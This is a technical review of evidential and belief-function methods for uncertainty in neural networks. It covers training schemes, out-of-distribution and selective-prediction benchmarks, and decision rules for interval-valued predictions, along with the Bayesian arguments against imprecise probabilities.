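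Like other prototype networks, ENNreg, which predicts numbers, does not guarantee that the gap shrinks as training data grow. With Denœux's 2025 replacement the gap does shrink, at least when estimating the average of repeated readings, because the precision grows in proportion to the number of readings.

### Learning the gap from many models

One reply to the critics is to stop trying to learn from the labels something they do not contain. Shen and colleagues attribute the fixed target to the use of a single network. A Bayesian method considers many networks, and their disagreement about familiar inputs shrinks as data accumulate. With only one network, there is no such disagreement for the distribution over class probabilities to represent.

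Their remedy, bootstrap distillation, puts the disagreement back:

1. Draw 100 random subsets of the training data, each containing 80% of it.
2. Train an ordinary softmax classifier on each subset.
3. For every training image, collect the 100 probability vectors that these classifiers predict.
4. Train one evidential network so that its Dirichlet distribution for the image fits the 100 vectors.

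The evidential network now has a target that depends on the data. If the classifiers agree, the 100 vectors lie close together and the network learns to output a lot of evidence. As the training set grew in the sample-size experiment, this network's uncertainty fell steadily and eventually vanished. The network still needs only one pass at prediction time. Shen and colleagues point out that the objection from scoring rules does not apply, because the network is trained on the spread of the predictions rather than on a single label.

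The resulting gap would shrink at the right rate, but its absolute size would still depend on the procedure. For a simple frequency, such as the share of malignant cases among $n$ lesions, the standard deviation between random subsets that each contain 80% of the records is half of that between entirely new samples of size $n$, because the subsets share most of their members. A Dirichlet distribution fitted to that spread would have about four times as much evidence as there are records, so 100 lesions would count as about 400. Neural networks also vary with their random starting weights, so the factor for them will not be exactly four.

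Training 100 classifiers also takes a lot of computation, which removes part of the reason for using evidential networks. It is possible to train fewer, but Shen and colleagues tried between 5 and 100 and found that more models were better at detecting unfamiliar images, especially when trained on CIFAR-100.

Older distillation methods get their target from models that differ only in their random starting weights, or from one network that randomly switches off some of its units. Those models all learn from the same examples, so training on different subsets of the data is a more direct way to find out what a model would have learned from a different sample.

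### The Bayesian reformulations of 2026

Two papers from 2026 defend single networks by giving them a stronger Bayesian justification. Liu and colleagues interpret the network's evidence as a generalised Bayesian update, in which each label counts as a chosen number of observations instead of one. They separate three sources of uncertainty: chance in the label, the spread of class probabilities for a given input and network (which they call distributional uncertainty), and doubt about which network is right. A single network represents only the first two. They argue that the ignorance mass measures distributional uncertainty, and they accept that this mass does not go to zero even with unlimited data.

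An experiment with corrupted CIFAR-10 images supports this division. As Liu and colleagues made the corruption stronger, the ignorance mass, the mutual information and the variance of the Dirichlet distribution rose together, while the disagreement within an ensemble of networks followed a different trend. The first three are all roughly proportional to $1/S$, so some agreement among them is expected, and the contrast with the ensemble is more informative.

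Their method changes the prior weight, which in ordinary evidential learning is the number of classes $K$, so that it falls towards a constant as the evidence grows. If the constant is 2, an input with ten classes and 100 units of evidence has an ignorance mass of 0.02 instead of 0.09. They also adjust the penalty during training according to the current total of the Dirichlet parameters. Neither change takes into account the number of training examples near an input. The reformulation resolves the inconsistency by renaming the ignorance mass, but it gives up evidential learning's original interpretation that a wide gap means more data would help.

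Tang and colleagues derive their loss from variational inference, a standard way of approximating Bayesian updates, which leads them to penalize all classes, including the correct one. This stops the unlimited growth of evidence under the 2018 loss, but it brings the method under Shen's theorem. On CIFAR-10 they used a penalty weight of 0.5. For a photograph with a perfectly clear label, one can calculate that the loss as printed is lowest at an evidence of about 0.35 for the correct class, which leaves an ignorance mass of 0.97. The predicted class is still correct, so accuracy need not suffer, but a user who took the number literally would conclude that the network knows almost nothing about a clear photograph. They also prove a bound on the gap between training error and true error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. That bound concerns how often the predictions are wrong and does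 not narrow the belief interval.

### A useful heuristic?

Some researchers accept the criticism but still use the method. In *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026) use evidential learning to estimate how relevant search results are from the clicks they receive. Their network outputs a distribution over each result's relevance, and a second set of distributions describes how likely users are to look at each position on the page. They show that their own objective has the flaw the critics describe. It averages the likelihood of the observed clicks over the distributions, and an average can never exceed the maximum, so distributions concentrated on the best single values always score at least as well as any wider ones, even if a result has been shown only a few times.

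Nis Meinert and colleagues studied the regression version of evidential learning and concluded that practitioners should use it as a reasonable proxy for uncertainty, not as an exact measurement. To guard against overly narrow distributions, training usually includes a term that rewards wide ones, and the weight on that term then sets the width.

The analysis by Jürgens and colleagues suggests why such a proxy can work. They show that a penalty on evidence is equivalent to fixing the total uncertainty across the training examples at a level that depends on λ. Training distributes this total among the examples, and inputs that are hard to fit may well receive a larger share. Comparing the gaps of two photographs under one network can then be informative, although at the exact minimum of Shen's loss all familiar inputs would have the same gap. Comparing the gaps of two networks with different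 penalty weights is not informative, nor is comparing one clinic's network before and after the clinic doubles its records, because the predictions may improve a great deal while the gap, which the penalty sets, stays the same.

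## How well does the gap flag unfamiliar inputs and errors?

Researchers can't directly check how much a network knows about a photograph, so they test uncertainty scores indirectly. In out-of-distribution detection, they mix familiar test images with images from another collection and check whether the unfamiliar ones get higher scores. In selective prediction, they remove the most uncertain cases, as if handing them to a person, and measure the accuracy on the rest. A score that does well in these tests is useful in practice, but it doesn't necessarily measure what the network doesn't know.

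### What the two tests reward

The usual measure of detection is AUROC, here the chance that a random unfamiliar image scores higher than a random familiar one. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a network with a gap of 0.001 on every familiar image and 0.002 on every unfamiliar one would have a perfect AUROC of 1. But anyone who read its intervals would think it knew almost everything about both kinds of image.

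Detecting unfamiliar inputs is also about where an image comes from, while epistemic uncertainty is about its label. A pencil drawing of a cat may look like nothing in the training set and still obviously show a cat. The network may have no basis for labeling a photograph of a rare breed, even if the photograph comes from the same collection as the training data.

Some methods detect unfamiliar inputs well because of how they compute the interval. The method in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) counts the training examples near an input in feature space and gives closer examples more weight. If all $e$ units of this evidence are for cat, the interval for cat runs from $\alpha^{1/e}$ to 1, where the designer chooses the threshold $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the lower end is 0.98 for 100 units, 0.1 for one unit and almost 0 for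 a tenth of a unit. Images far from the training data therefore get wide intervals whether or not their labels are in doubt.

A score does better at selective prediction if it flags cases whose outcome depends on chance. Suppose a network classifies 1,000 lesions, of which 200 belong to the well-documented type with even odds. It gets 100 of those wrong, along with 5% of the other 800, so its accuracy is 86%. Referring the 200 to a doctor raises the accuracy on the rest to 95%. But a perfect measure of ignorance would give those 200 lesions narrow gaps, because the data have established their odds. If that measure led to the referral of 200 typical lesions of other types instead, the accuracy on the rest would fall to 84%.

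### The random-set network

Manchingal and colleagues compared their random-set network with five other models, all built on ResNet50, a standard image network. They trained every model from scratch for 200 passes through the data, except that for ImageNet they started from pre-trained weights. They used the same batch size, learning-rate schedule and image augmentation for every model and tuned none of them separately. The unfamiliar images came from SVHN (photographs of house numbers), Intel Image (landscapes and streets), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and ImageNet-O, which contains objects outside ImageNet's thousand classes.

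| | Random-set network | Ensemble of five networks | Ordinary softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 93.5% | 92.7% | 92.1% |
| Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | 71.6% | 70.5% | 65.5% |
| Accuracy, ImageNet | 79.9% | 78.8% | 78.6% |
| Calibration error, CIFAR-10 | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0.067 |
| Calibration error, ImageNet | 0.142 | 0.194 | 0.400 |
| AUROC, CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 0.949 | 0.938 | 0.931 |
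| AUROC, CIFAR-10 against Intel Image | 0.974 | 0.943 | 0.878 |
| AUROC, MNIST against Fashion-MNIST | 0.939 | 0.923 | 0.838 |
| AUROC, ImageNet against ImageNet-O | 0.604 | 0.554 | 0.543 |

The random-set network has the highest AUROC in every row. On SVHN its lead over the ensemble is only 0.011, and an ordinary softmax network comes close to both. The accuracies on the smaller data sets are averages over five runs, but the AUROCs have no measure of spread, so the lead on SVHN could be smaller than the variation between runs.

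The ordinary network's calibration error of 0.400 on ImageNet is odd. The network was wrong on 21.4% of the images, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.214 of the error. The rest must come from underconfidence, which is unusual for a softmax classifier and suggests that the shared training recipe did not suit this network.

The random-set version of BERT had a much larger advantage over the ordinary version. It classified 96.9% of BBC news articles correctly, compared with 94.2%, and separated them from tweets with an AUROC of 0.952, compared with 0.567.

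All these AUROCs evaluate the entropy of the pignistic probabilities, not the gap between belief and plausibility. Entropy is just as high when the classes are known to be equally likely as when nothing is known about them, and we can compute it from any classifier's probabilities. The results show that training on sets of classes can produce more useful probabilities, but they don't show whether the interval adds anything.

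### How wide the gaps were

Neither the paper nor its appendix reports an AUROC for the gap. They do give the average and standard deviation of the predicted class's gap, which is enough to estimate roughly how well the gap separates the two kinds of image. The last two columns below show the difference between the averages divided by the typical standard deviation, for the gap and for the entropy.

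| Familiar and unfamiliar images | Gap, familiar | Gap, unfamiliar | Separation by gap | Separation by entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.007 | 0.260 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| CIFAR-10, Intel Image | 0.007 | 0.587 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.006 | 0.072 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| MNIST, Fashion-MNIST | 0.001 | 0.070 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| ImageNet, ImageNet-O | 0.238 | 0.272 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The average gap is larger on unfamiliar images in every row, by a factor of 37 on SVHN. But the standard deviation on SVHN is 0.322, larger than the average, so many SVHN images must have had gaps close to zero. Entropy separates familiar from unfamiliar images better than the gap does in all five rows. This comparison is only a rough guide, because most gaps on familiar images are nearly zero and a few are large, so an AUROC calculated from the individual gaps could give a different result.

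ImageNet-O was designed to be hard, and contains only photographs that a trained classifier had confidently assigned to a wrong ImageNet class. With a vision transformer in place of ResNet50, the average gap was 0.108 on ImageNet and 0.195 on ImageNet-O. The separation was 0.4, compared with 0.7 for entropy. Changing only the backbone cut the average gap on the familiar images by more than half.

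The choice of sets also affects the gap. Manchingal and colleagues usually choose them from a t-SNE map. When they used UMAP instead, the average gap on SVHN rose from 0.260 to 0.341, while the gap on CIFAR-10 stayed at 0.007. The network with all 1,024 subsets had wider gaps on both datasets, averaging 0.408 on SVHN with a reported standard deviation of 0.07. Its separation was about 3, compared with 1.1 for the network with 30 outputs. Its AUROC by entropy was lower, at 0.934 against 0.949. Manchingal and colleagues cite this when they recommend using fewer sets, though someone who cared about the gap might prefer all 1,024.

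For errors, the evidence is a plot showing that wrong predictions on CIFAR-10 tend to have wider gaps than correct ones. Among the errors, gaps are widest for birds, cats, deer and dogs. CIFAR-10 has equal numbers of images per class, so a shortage of examples does not explain this. Cats and dogs look alike, and the gap probably partly reflects that similarity.

In individual examples, the gap flags some rotated digits but not others. An ordinary network classified a rotated 8 as a 6 with 99.95% confidence, while the random-set network correctly chose 8 with a probability of 0.50 and a gap of 0.58. The rotated 1 discussed earlier had a gap of only about 0.02.

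Manchingal and colleagues also attacked the networks, using the gradient of the loss to find the most harmful pixel changes. At the strongest setting, the random-set network still classified 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, while the ordinary network classified none correctly. They explain that the gradient was zero wherever the network was certain and correct, so the attack left those images unchanged. Pixel changes found by another method might still cause it to misclassify images.

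### Seven collections of unfamiliar images

Antonin Sulc's *Neural Networks with Differentiable Belief-Function Layers* tests the gap more directly, because its fusion network uses the ignorance mass as the detection score, and that mass equals the gap for every class. Sulc trained each method with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using five random seeds, and averaged the AUROC over seven collections: CIFAR-100, SVHN, textures, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and two kinds of random noise.

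| Method | Accuracy | Average AUROC | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three heads, Yager's rule | 94.3% | 0.860 ± 0.055 | 34% |
| Three heads, Dempster's rule | 94.3% | 0.912 ± 0.012 | 29% |
| Evidential deep learning | 94.0% | 0.895 ± 0.031 | 34% |
| Energy score | 94.3% | 0.863 ± 0.056 | 35% |
| Highest softmax probability | 94.3% | 0.653 ± 0.033 | 85% |
| Ensemble of five networks | 94.2% | 0.954 ± 0.002 | 16% |

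The last column gives the share of familiar images that a threshold flags when it catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones. With Yager's rule, a threshold on the gap would flag about a third of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs. The energy score does equally well without belief functions. It sums the exponentials of the class scores, much as an evidential network sums its evidence.

Dempster's rule does better than Yager's here, probably in part because Yager's rule counts ambiguity as ignorance. In the earlier example of two identical heads split almost evenly between cat and dog, the ignorance mass was 0.46 under Yager's rule and 0.003 under Dempster's. If both heads put 0.4 on cat and 0.6 on Θ for an unfamiliar photograph, both rules give an ignorance mass of 0.36. Yager's rule would therefore flag the familiar but ambiguous photograph before the unfamiliar one.

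Sulc calculated the softmax baselines (the energy score and the highest probability) from the outputs of the Yager network, without training a separate softmax classifier. The Yager network was not trained to produce good softmax scores, so the low AUROC of 0.653 may be weak evidence of how ordinary classifiers perform.

### Why the comparisons disagree about ensembles

In the random-set paper, the ensemble does worse than the random-set network on every detection test. It barely beats softmax on SVHN, though its lead is larger on Intel Image and Fashion-MNIST. In Sulc's comparison, the ensemble is far ahead of every other method. These results don't directly contradict each other, since Sulc did not test a random-set network, but they give very different impressions of how strong a baseline the ensemble is for belief-function methods.

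Part of the difference comes from the test images. Sulc's average includes pure noise, on which a single network can behave erratically. The spread across seeds was 0.055 for the Yager network but 0.002 for the ensemble, probably because averaging five networks cancels much of the variation. Averaging may help less on SVHN alone, which Manchingal and colleagues used. Sulc also ranked images by the ignorance mass, while Manchingal and colleagues ranked them by entropy.

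Tuning may matter most, because a shared training recipe favours the methods it suits. One Bayesian method in the random-set paper reached only 80.3% on CIFAR-10, and Manchingal and colleagues acknowledge that the method's designers had optimised it for a smaller network and used stronger augmentation.

*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions* (Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues, 2025), a second paper from the same group, shows how much such choices can change the results. It used an ensemble of 15 networks instead of five. On CIFAR-10 the ensemble was more accurate than the random-set network (93.8% against 93.0%) and had a much lower calibration error (0.008 against 0.051). On CIFAR-100 it was also more accurate (74.1% against 71.2%). Evidential deep learning reached only 59.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in that paper, against 94.0% in Sulc's.

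### Scoring the intervals themselves

The 2025 framework scores sets of probabilities without first reducing them to a single distribution. For each image it adds two terms,

$$-\ln \mathrm{Pl}(\{y\}) + \lambda\, N(m)$$

where $y$ is the correct class and $N$ is non-specificity, here with natural logarithms. The first term is the distance from the label to the nearest distribution in the credal set, which works out as minus the logarithm of the plausibility. Low totals are better. The weight λ expresses how much the user minds vague answers.

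A small λ penalizes vagueness too little. A network that put all its mass on Θ for every CIFAR-10 image would have a plausibility of 1 for the correct class and a total of 2.30λ. At λ = 0.1 that is 0.23, which is better (lower) than the random-set network's 0.40. In the published ranking at this setting, evidential deep learning is third of six despite its 59.1% accuracy, and the random-set network is last.

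At λ = 1 the random-set network has the lowest, and best, score at 0.407, but a Bayesian network scores 0.409 and the ensemble 0.415, differences too small to mean much. The same ensemble scores 0.195 when its members are averaged into a single distribution, which has no gap. This weight also gives ignorance and known even odds the same penalty. Putting all the mass on {cat, fox} adds ln 2, or 0.69, and so does giving each a probability of 0.5.

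In *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) derived every score from the same predictions to separate the effect of intervals from the effect of better networks. They took several predictions per image from an ensemble or a Bayesian network. For one set of scores, they formed intervals from the lowest and highest probability of each class. For the other, they treated the predictions as equally likely and measured their spread. The study covers six kinds of network with ten runs each, on CIFAR-10, tissue slides and photographs of ships. It leaves out random-set and Dirichlet networks because their outputs can't be derived from another network's predictions. Two of its authors helped design the random-set network.

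| Score | AUROC, SVHN | AUROC, Fashion-MNIST | Selective prediction, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-specificity of the intervals | 0.830 | 0.880 | 0.982 |
| Largest gap of any set of classes | 0.804 | 0.863 | 0.982 |
| Highest minus lowest entropy | 0.780 | 0.874 | 0.976 |
| Wasserstein distance (spread) | 0.817 | 0.873 | 0.982 |
| Mutual information (spread) | 0.766 | 0.864 | 0.981 |

The last column is the accuracy averaged over all shares of rejected images. The scores hardly differ there because the networks are already accurate and all the scores reject much the same images. In detection, non-specificity was the best score on average for all four pairs of data sets in the main comparison, beating the largest gap each time. The largest gap still accounts for more than the top class's gap, which can miss ignorance about the other classes. However, the study has no row for the entropy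 of the averaged prediction, so it cannot show whether any of these scores beats ordinary confidence.

A more direct test is to check whether the intervals contain the true class probabilities. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (Hofman, Löhr et al., 2026) defines coverage as the share of inputs whose true class probabilities lie in the predicted set, and efficiency as 1 minus the average width of the class intervals. Both measures are needed because predicting [0, 1] for every class gives perfect coverage but an efficiency of 0. The true probabilities are rarely known, so researchers have to estimate them, for example from the labels of many annotators.

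An evidential network could do well on this test without measuring ignorance. At the minimum of the loss that Shen and colleagues analysed, the network would have perfect coverage, and its efficiency would depend only on the number of classes and the penalty weight the designer chose.

The published results for the random-set network allow a partial check of whether its intervals contain the true probability of the predicted class. The pignistic probability always lies inside the interval, so if every interval also contained the true probability, the two could differ by no more than the interval's width. The calibration error averages these differences over groups of images, so in that case it could not exceed the average gap, apart from a little sampling noise. On CIFAR-10, the calibration error is 0.048 and the average gap is 0.007, so many of the intervals must miss the true probability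 even on familiar photographs. On ImageNet, the calibration error of 0.142 is below the average gap of 0.238, which is consistent with good coverage but does not establish it.

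## How should one decide with an interval instead of a probability?

A doctor who receives an interval from a network still has to decide what to do about the lesion. With a single probability, the standard rule is to maximise expected utility. The doctor scores every outcome, weights the scores by their probabilities under each option, and takes the option with the highest total. With an interval, each option has a range of expected utilities. If the ranges overlap, the doctor needs a further rule, and the proposed rules can lead to different choices.

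### Treat, wait or test

Suppose the doctor can treat the lesion, wait, or order a slow and painful test. Write $u(a,\theta)$ for the score of option $a$ when the true state is θ. The lower and upper expected utilities are

$$\underline{E}(a) = \sum_{A} m(A)\min_{\theta \in A} u(a,\theta), \qquad \overline{E}(a) = \sum_{A} m(A)\max_{\theta \in A} u(a,\theta)$$

An option's lower expected utility is the sum, over all focal sets, of each set's mass times the option's worst score within that set. The upper expected utility uses the best score. Denœux (2018) notes in the review *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* that these are also the lowest and highest expected utilities that any distribution in the credal set gives.

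The intervals [0.1, 0.9] and [0.48, 0.52] for malignancy have the same midpoint, 0.5. The wide one comes from masses of 0.1 on each class and 0.8 on Θ, and the narrow one comes from masses of 0.48 on each class and 0.04 on Θ.

| Option | Score if malignant | Score if benign | Expected utility, wide interval | Expected utility, narrow interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | 90 | 40 | 45 to 85 | 64 to 66 |
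| Wait | 0 | 100 | 10 to 90 | 48 to 52 |
| Test | 58 | 58 | 58 | 58 |

A pessimist compares the actions' lower expected utilities, and an optimist compares the upper ones. The Hurwicz rule takes a weighted average of the two, $\nu\underline{E}(a) + (1-\nu)\overline{E}(a)$, where ν is the pessimism index that Tong and colleagues also use in their training loss. The pignistic rule calculates an ordinary expected utility from the pignistic probability, which is 0.5 for both intervals.

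Some rules may leave several options open. Interval dominance discards an option if its upper expected utility is below the lower expected utility of another. Maximality discards an option if some other option has a higher expected utility under every distribution in the credal set. E-admissibility keeps an option only if it is the best under at least one distribution in the set.

| Rule | Wide interval | Narrow interval |
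|---|---|---|
| Lower expected utility | Test | Treat |
| Upper expected utility | Wait | Treat |
| Hurwicz, ν = 0.5 | Treat | Treat |
| Pignistic | Treat | Treat |
| Interval dominance | Treat, wait or test | Treat |
| Maximality | Treat, wait or test | Treat |
| E-admissibility | Treat or wait | Treat |

With the narrow interval, the choice of rule doesn't matter. With the wide one, the Hurwicz rule gives waiting if ν is below 0.125, treating if it is between 0.125 and 0.675, and testing if it is above 0.675. Thomas Strat proposed reading ν as the decision-maker's probability that the ambiguity will turn out badly, which brings back the single probability that the interval was supposed to avoid.

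The pessimist's choice of the test is also odd, because nobody who settled on one probability of malignancy would order it. At any single probability, either treating or waiting scores at least 60, which is more than the test scores.

A different weakness of the pignistic rule is that its result depends on how one lists the answers. If the doctor splits "benign" into two types of harmless lesion, the mass on Θ divides three ways, the pignistic probability of malignancy falls from 0.5 to 0.37, and the best option changes from treating to waiting. Denœux gives a similar example in which an investor's choice depends on whether the list of economic scenarios mentions life on Mars. Smets answered that one must first choose a "betting frame", but it is often unclear how to choose it.

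Jean-Yves Jaffray extended the usual axioms of expected utility to belief functions and added an axiom that one set of outcomes is at least as desirable as another if its worst and best outcomes are respectively at least as good as the other's. Only the worst and best outcomes in each focal set can then affect the decision. This excludes the pignistic rule and leaves a general form of the Hurwicz rule, in which the pessimism index may vary with those outcomes.

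If naming the right class scores 1 and naming a wrong one scores 0, the lower expected utility of naming a class is its belief and the upper is its plausibility. The pessimist therefore picks the class with the highest belief, and the optimist picks the class with the highest plausibility. Suppose a photograph yields masses of 0.35 on cat, 0.15 on fox and 0.5 on {fox, rabbit}. The pessimist picks cat, which has a belief of 0.35, and the optimist picks fox, which has a plausibility of 0.65. Choosing by pignistic probability also gives fox, at 0.40. In an evidential network, the gap between belief and plausibility is the same for every class, so these three rules always pick the same class. The width of the network's intervals can change a decision only if the stakes are unequal or the system may decline to answer.

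### Answering with a set

Interval dominance is a simple rule that lets a system decline to choose a single class. The system returns every class whose plausibility is at least as high as the belief in each of the other classes, so it returns a single class only if that class's interval lies entirely above all the others.

Denœux compared two decision rules on the heart-disease data, using the masses behind the logistic regression on age and cholesterol. A rule that always names one class was wrong for 31.4% of the men. Interval dominance was wrong for 12.0% and gave no single answer for 42.2%. On the men that interval dominance set aside, the single-answer rule was wrong 46% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. Setting these men aside is therefore better than naming one class only if a referral is less than about 46% as bad as a mistake.

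The drop in errors looks less impressive for the men who had had a heart attack. Interval dominance correctly identified about 10% of them, compared with 40% for the single-answer rule. It missed 28% and set aside 61%.

The study doesn't compare interval dominance with the obvious alternative of declining whenever the highest ordinary probability is below a threshold, but we can work out the difference from the two-class formulas in the softmax analysis. Under those formulas, interval dominance names θ₁ alone only if $e^{w^+} \geq e^{w^-} + 1$. With no evidence against θ₁, this requires a softmax probability of at least 0.67. With a total weight of 3 against it, 0.51 is enough. Interval dominance therefore never declines when the softmax probability is above 0.67, and it gives firm answers at nearly even odds if the evidence is plentiful and contradictory, though a doctor would probably want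 to hear about those cases too.

Most of the declined cases seem to reflect chance, since men of the same age with the same cholesterol can have different outcomes. The role of chance can be measured more precisely in the simulated data with three classes, because Denœux knew the distributions and could estimate that even a perfect classifier would err 24.6% of the time. The network erred 25.7% of the time, so only about one percentage point came from what it had failed to learn. Interval dominance lowered the rate of wrong single answers to 17.5% by answering with a set for 19% of the points. Another 1.3% of the points got a pair that left out the true class. The sets lie where the classes overlap, and nearly all of them must reflect aleatoric uncertainty.

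Tong and colleagues' prototype classifier lets the user choose how much a vague answer is worth by setting a tolerance γ. The right class alone scores 1, and a pair of classes that contains it scores γ. At γ = 0.5, a pair is worth no more than a random pick from it. At γ = 1, any set that contains the right class scores 1, so the classifier answered every question with the set of all classes and got a perfect score. On CIFAR-10, it gave a set instead of a single class for 0.5% of images at γ = 0.6, 1.8% at 0.7, 14% at 0.8 and 23% at 0.9.

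In one example, a classifier mistook a cat for a dog. With the tolerance γ set to 0.6, its answer became "cat or dog", which raised the score for that image from 0 to 0.6. Its answer for a dog it had classified correctly also became "cat or dog", which lowered that score from 1 to 0.6. At γ = 0.7, the classifiers with prototypes scored lower than softmax classifiers under the same scoring, because they were too cautious with images they would have classified correctly. At higher tolerances below 1, they scored better.

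The classifier puts mass only on single classes and Θ, so its set-valued answers come from the scoring. With masses of 0.5 on cat and 0.5 on dog, and none on Θ, the pair scores 0.8 at γ = 0.8, while either class alone scores 0.5. An ordinary probability distribution with known even odds gives the same answer, so a set-valued answer doesn't show that the network lacks evidence.

### A threshold for each input

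A simpler decision is whether to accept a prediction or send it to a person. The usual method applies one entropy threshold to all inputs. In *Proximity-Based Evidence Retrieval for Uncertainty-Aware Neural Networks*, Gharoun, Khorshidi and colleagues (2025) propose a criterion that adapts to each image. They run the network many times with random units switched off, take a low percentile of each class's probabilities across the runs as its mass, and put the remainder on Θ. They then retrieve the three most similar images from a reserved collection and combine their masses with Dempster's rule. The system accepts a prediction only if the image and its neighbours point to the same class and both beliefs reach a set minimum.

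On 9,000 test images, with a convolutional network called BiT supplying the features, they compared the method with several entropy thresholds:

| Data set | Method | Correct, accepted | Wrong, accepted | Correct, sent for review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Neighbours | 6,606 | 104 | 1,577 |
| CIFAR-10 | Entropy below 0.4 | 6,555 | 121 | 1,636 |
| CIFAR-100 | Neighbours | 3,351 | 182 | 2,926 |
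| CIFAR-100 | Entropy below 0.4 | 4,171 | 599 | 2,094 |
| CIFAR-100 | Entropy below 0.3 | 3,176 | 257 | 3,089 |

The gain on CIFAR-10 is small. On CIFAR-100, the entropy threshold of 0.4 scored slightly higher than the neighbour-based method on a combined measure of accepting correct predictions and catching wrong ones (72.1 against 70.6), but it accepted three times as many errors. The threshold of 0.3 did worse than the neighbour-based method on both measures. The method still has a global threshold, because the minimum belief is the same for every image in a data set, and Gharoun and colleagues chose it by trying a range of values.

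An image's nearest neighbours can support the same wrong label. The network mistook a photo of a lion for a fox, and the photo's three nearest neighbours were all foxes, so the system confidently accepted the error. Using up to 50 neighbours made little difference to the results.

### The Bayesian objection

A Bayesian can reply that none of this needs intervals, because a distribution over probabilities also distinguishes a well-supported 0.5 from an unsupported one. The distribution might be flat for a type of lesion with no records, and concentrated near 0.5 after a thousand records, half of them malignant. An ensemble of networks does something similar through disagreement among its members, and in Sulc's comparison the ensemble detected unfamiliar images better than any belief-function method.

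The doctor can also use the distribution to see when the difference matters. If the doctor must choose now, only the average probability counts, and treating has an expected score of 65 in both cases. If the doctor could first look up the true share of malignant cases, a share below 0.4 would change the choice. Under the flat distribution, the lookup raises the expected score to 77, so it is worth up to 12 points. For the well-documented lesion, it is worth almost nothing. The Bayesian therefore measures the value of more information in the same units as the decision, whereas the pessimist orders the test without considering what it could reveal.

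Someone who maximises expected utility can also abstain, by adding "refer to a specialist" to the list of options and giving it its own score. If a rule leaves three options open, the doctor will still do one of them, and whatever decides the choice works like an unstated probability or an unstated index of pessimism.

Some have also argued that rational belief has to take the form of a single probability. In 1946 the physicist Richard Cox derived the laws of probability by requiring that any measure of plausibility be a real number, vary sensibly with the evidence, and come out the same however one calculates it. Leonard Savage derived from axioms about rational preferences that one should maximize expected utility using a single probability distribution.

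A third argument is that someone who treats belief as a fair price can be made to lose money whatever happens. Suppose this person has a belief of 0.1 in malignant and 0.1 in benign. They would sell a ticket for $10 that pays $100 if the lesion is malignant, and another for $10 that pays $100 if it is benign. One of the tickets must win, so they lose $80. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Smets accepted this argument and used the pignistic probability for betting to avoid a Dutch book, although Paul Snow disputed that this works.

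Elga (2010), in *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, makes the related argument that those who allow imprecise probabilities must explain how to act on them, and that no explanation is acceptable. The difficulty appears when two bets are offered one after the other. The first wins $15 if the lesion is benign and loses $10 if it is malignant. The second has the outcomes reversed. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5. A pessimist who has the interval [0.1, 0.9] for malignancy and considers each bet separately could expect to lose as much as $7.50 on either one, and so refuses both. Anyone with a single probability of malignancy would take at least one, because the first bet is favourable below 0.6 and the second above 0.4.

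New information can make a pessimist worse off. In a puzzle by the statistician Andrew Gelman, a boxer is about to fight a wrestler, nobody has any idea who will win, and someone tosses a fair coin. Suppose we learn only that the coin came up heads if the boxer won and tails if he lost. With sets of probabilities, the interval for heads then widens from exactly 0.5 to [0, 1], the same as the boxer's. *The boxer, the wrestler, and the coin flip, again* (2011) quotes Gelman's complaint that this "degrades our inference about the coin flip". A bet that wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails was worth $2.50 beforehand, but the pessimist now refuses it. Learning the reverse, that the coin came up heads if the boxer lost and tails if he won, would have the same effect, so the pessimist should pay not to be told either way. Dempster's rule instead keeps the coin at 0.5 and shrinks the boxer's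 interval from [0, 1] to exactly 0.5.

### What the defenders answer

The first condition of Cox's theorem is that plausibility is a single number. Belief function theory drops this condition, so the theorem can't settle whether one number is enough. Cox's original derivation also had gaps. Halpern constructed a counterexample, and later versions need extra assumptions to exclude it.

In reply to the betting objection, Walley's theory treats the two ends of the interval as different prices. The lower end is the most a person would pay for a ticket, and the upper end is the least they would sell it for. At prices in between, they don't trade. With the interval [0.1, 0.9], they would sell each ticket that pays $100 for $90, not $10, and no set of such trades guarantees a loss.

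Elga's two bets are harder to answer. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga assumes too much about rationality. One questionable assumption is that a person's choices, taken together, should never turn out worse than another series of choices open to them. Chandler shows that some but not all imprecise models satisfy a slightly weaker version of Elga's principle. Much also depends on whether the person knows the second bet is coming. Even a pessimist who considers both bets together will take them, since the total gain is certain.

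The best answer is that a Bayesian who knows nothing must choose a distribution arbitrarily, and the value of the lookup depends on that choice. The lookup was worth 12 points because the doctor treated all shares of malignant cases as equally likely. Suppose the doctor instead thought that such lesions were either always malignant or never, with even odds. The average is still 0.5, but the lookup is now worth 30 points. A doctor who knows nothing has no grounds for preferring either distribution. Elga quotes the philosopher Isaac Levi, who held that a definite number can be "unwarranted and arbitrary" on the available evidence.

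Some Bayesian statisticians share part of this worry. *The general problem I have with noninformatively-derived Bayesian probabilities* (2015), a post on Gelman's blog, argues that priors meant to express no information lead to conclusions that "tend to be too strong", but it recommends a more informative prior rather than an interval. *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016) goes further and argues that any method whose beliefs add up like probabilities will tend to give high probability to certain false hypotheses. It adds that giving up additivity is not enough, because beliefs must also meet a separate condition of validity. The random-set network's intervals on CIFAR-10 illustrate this, since many of them must miss the true probability.

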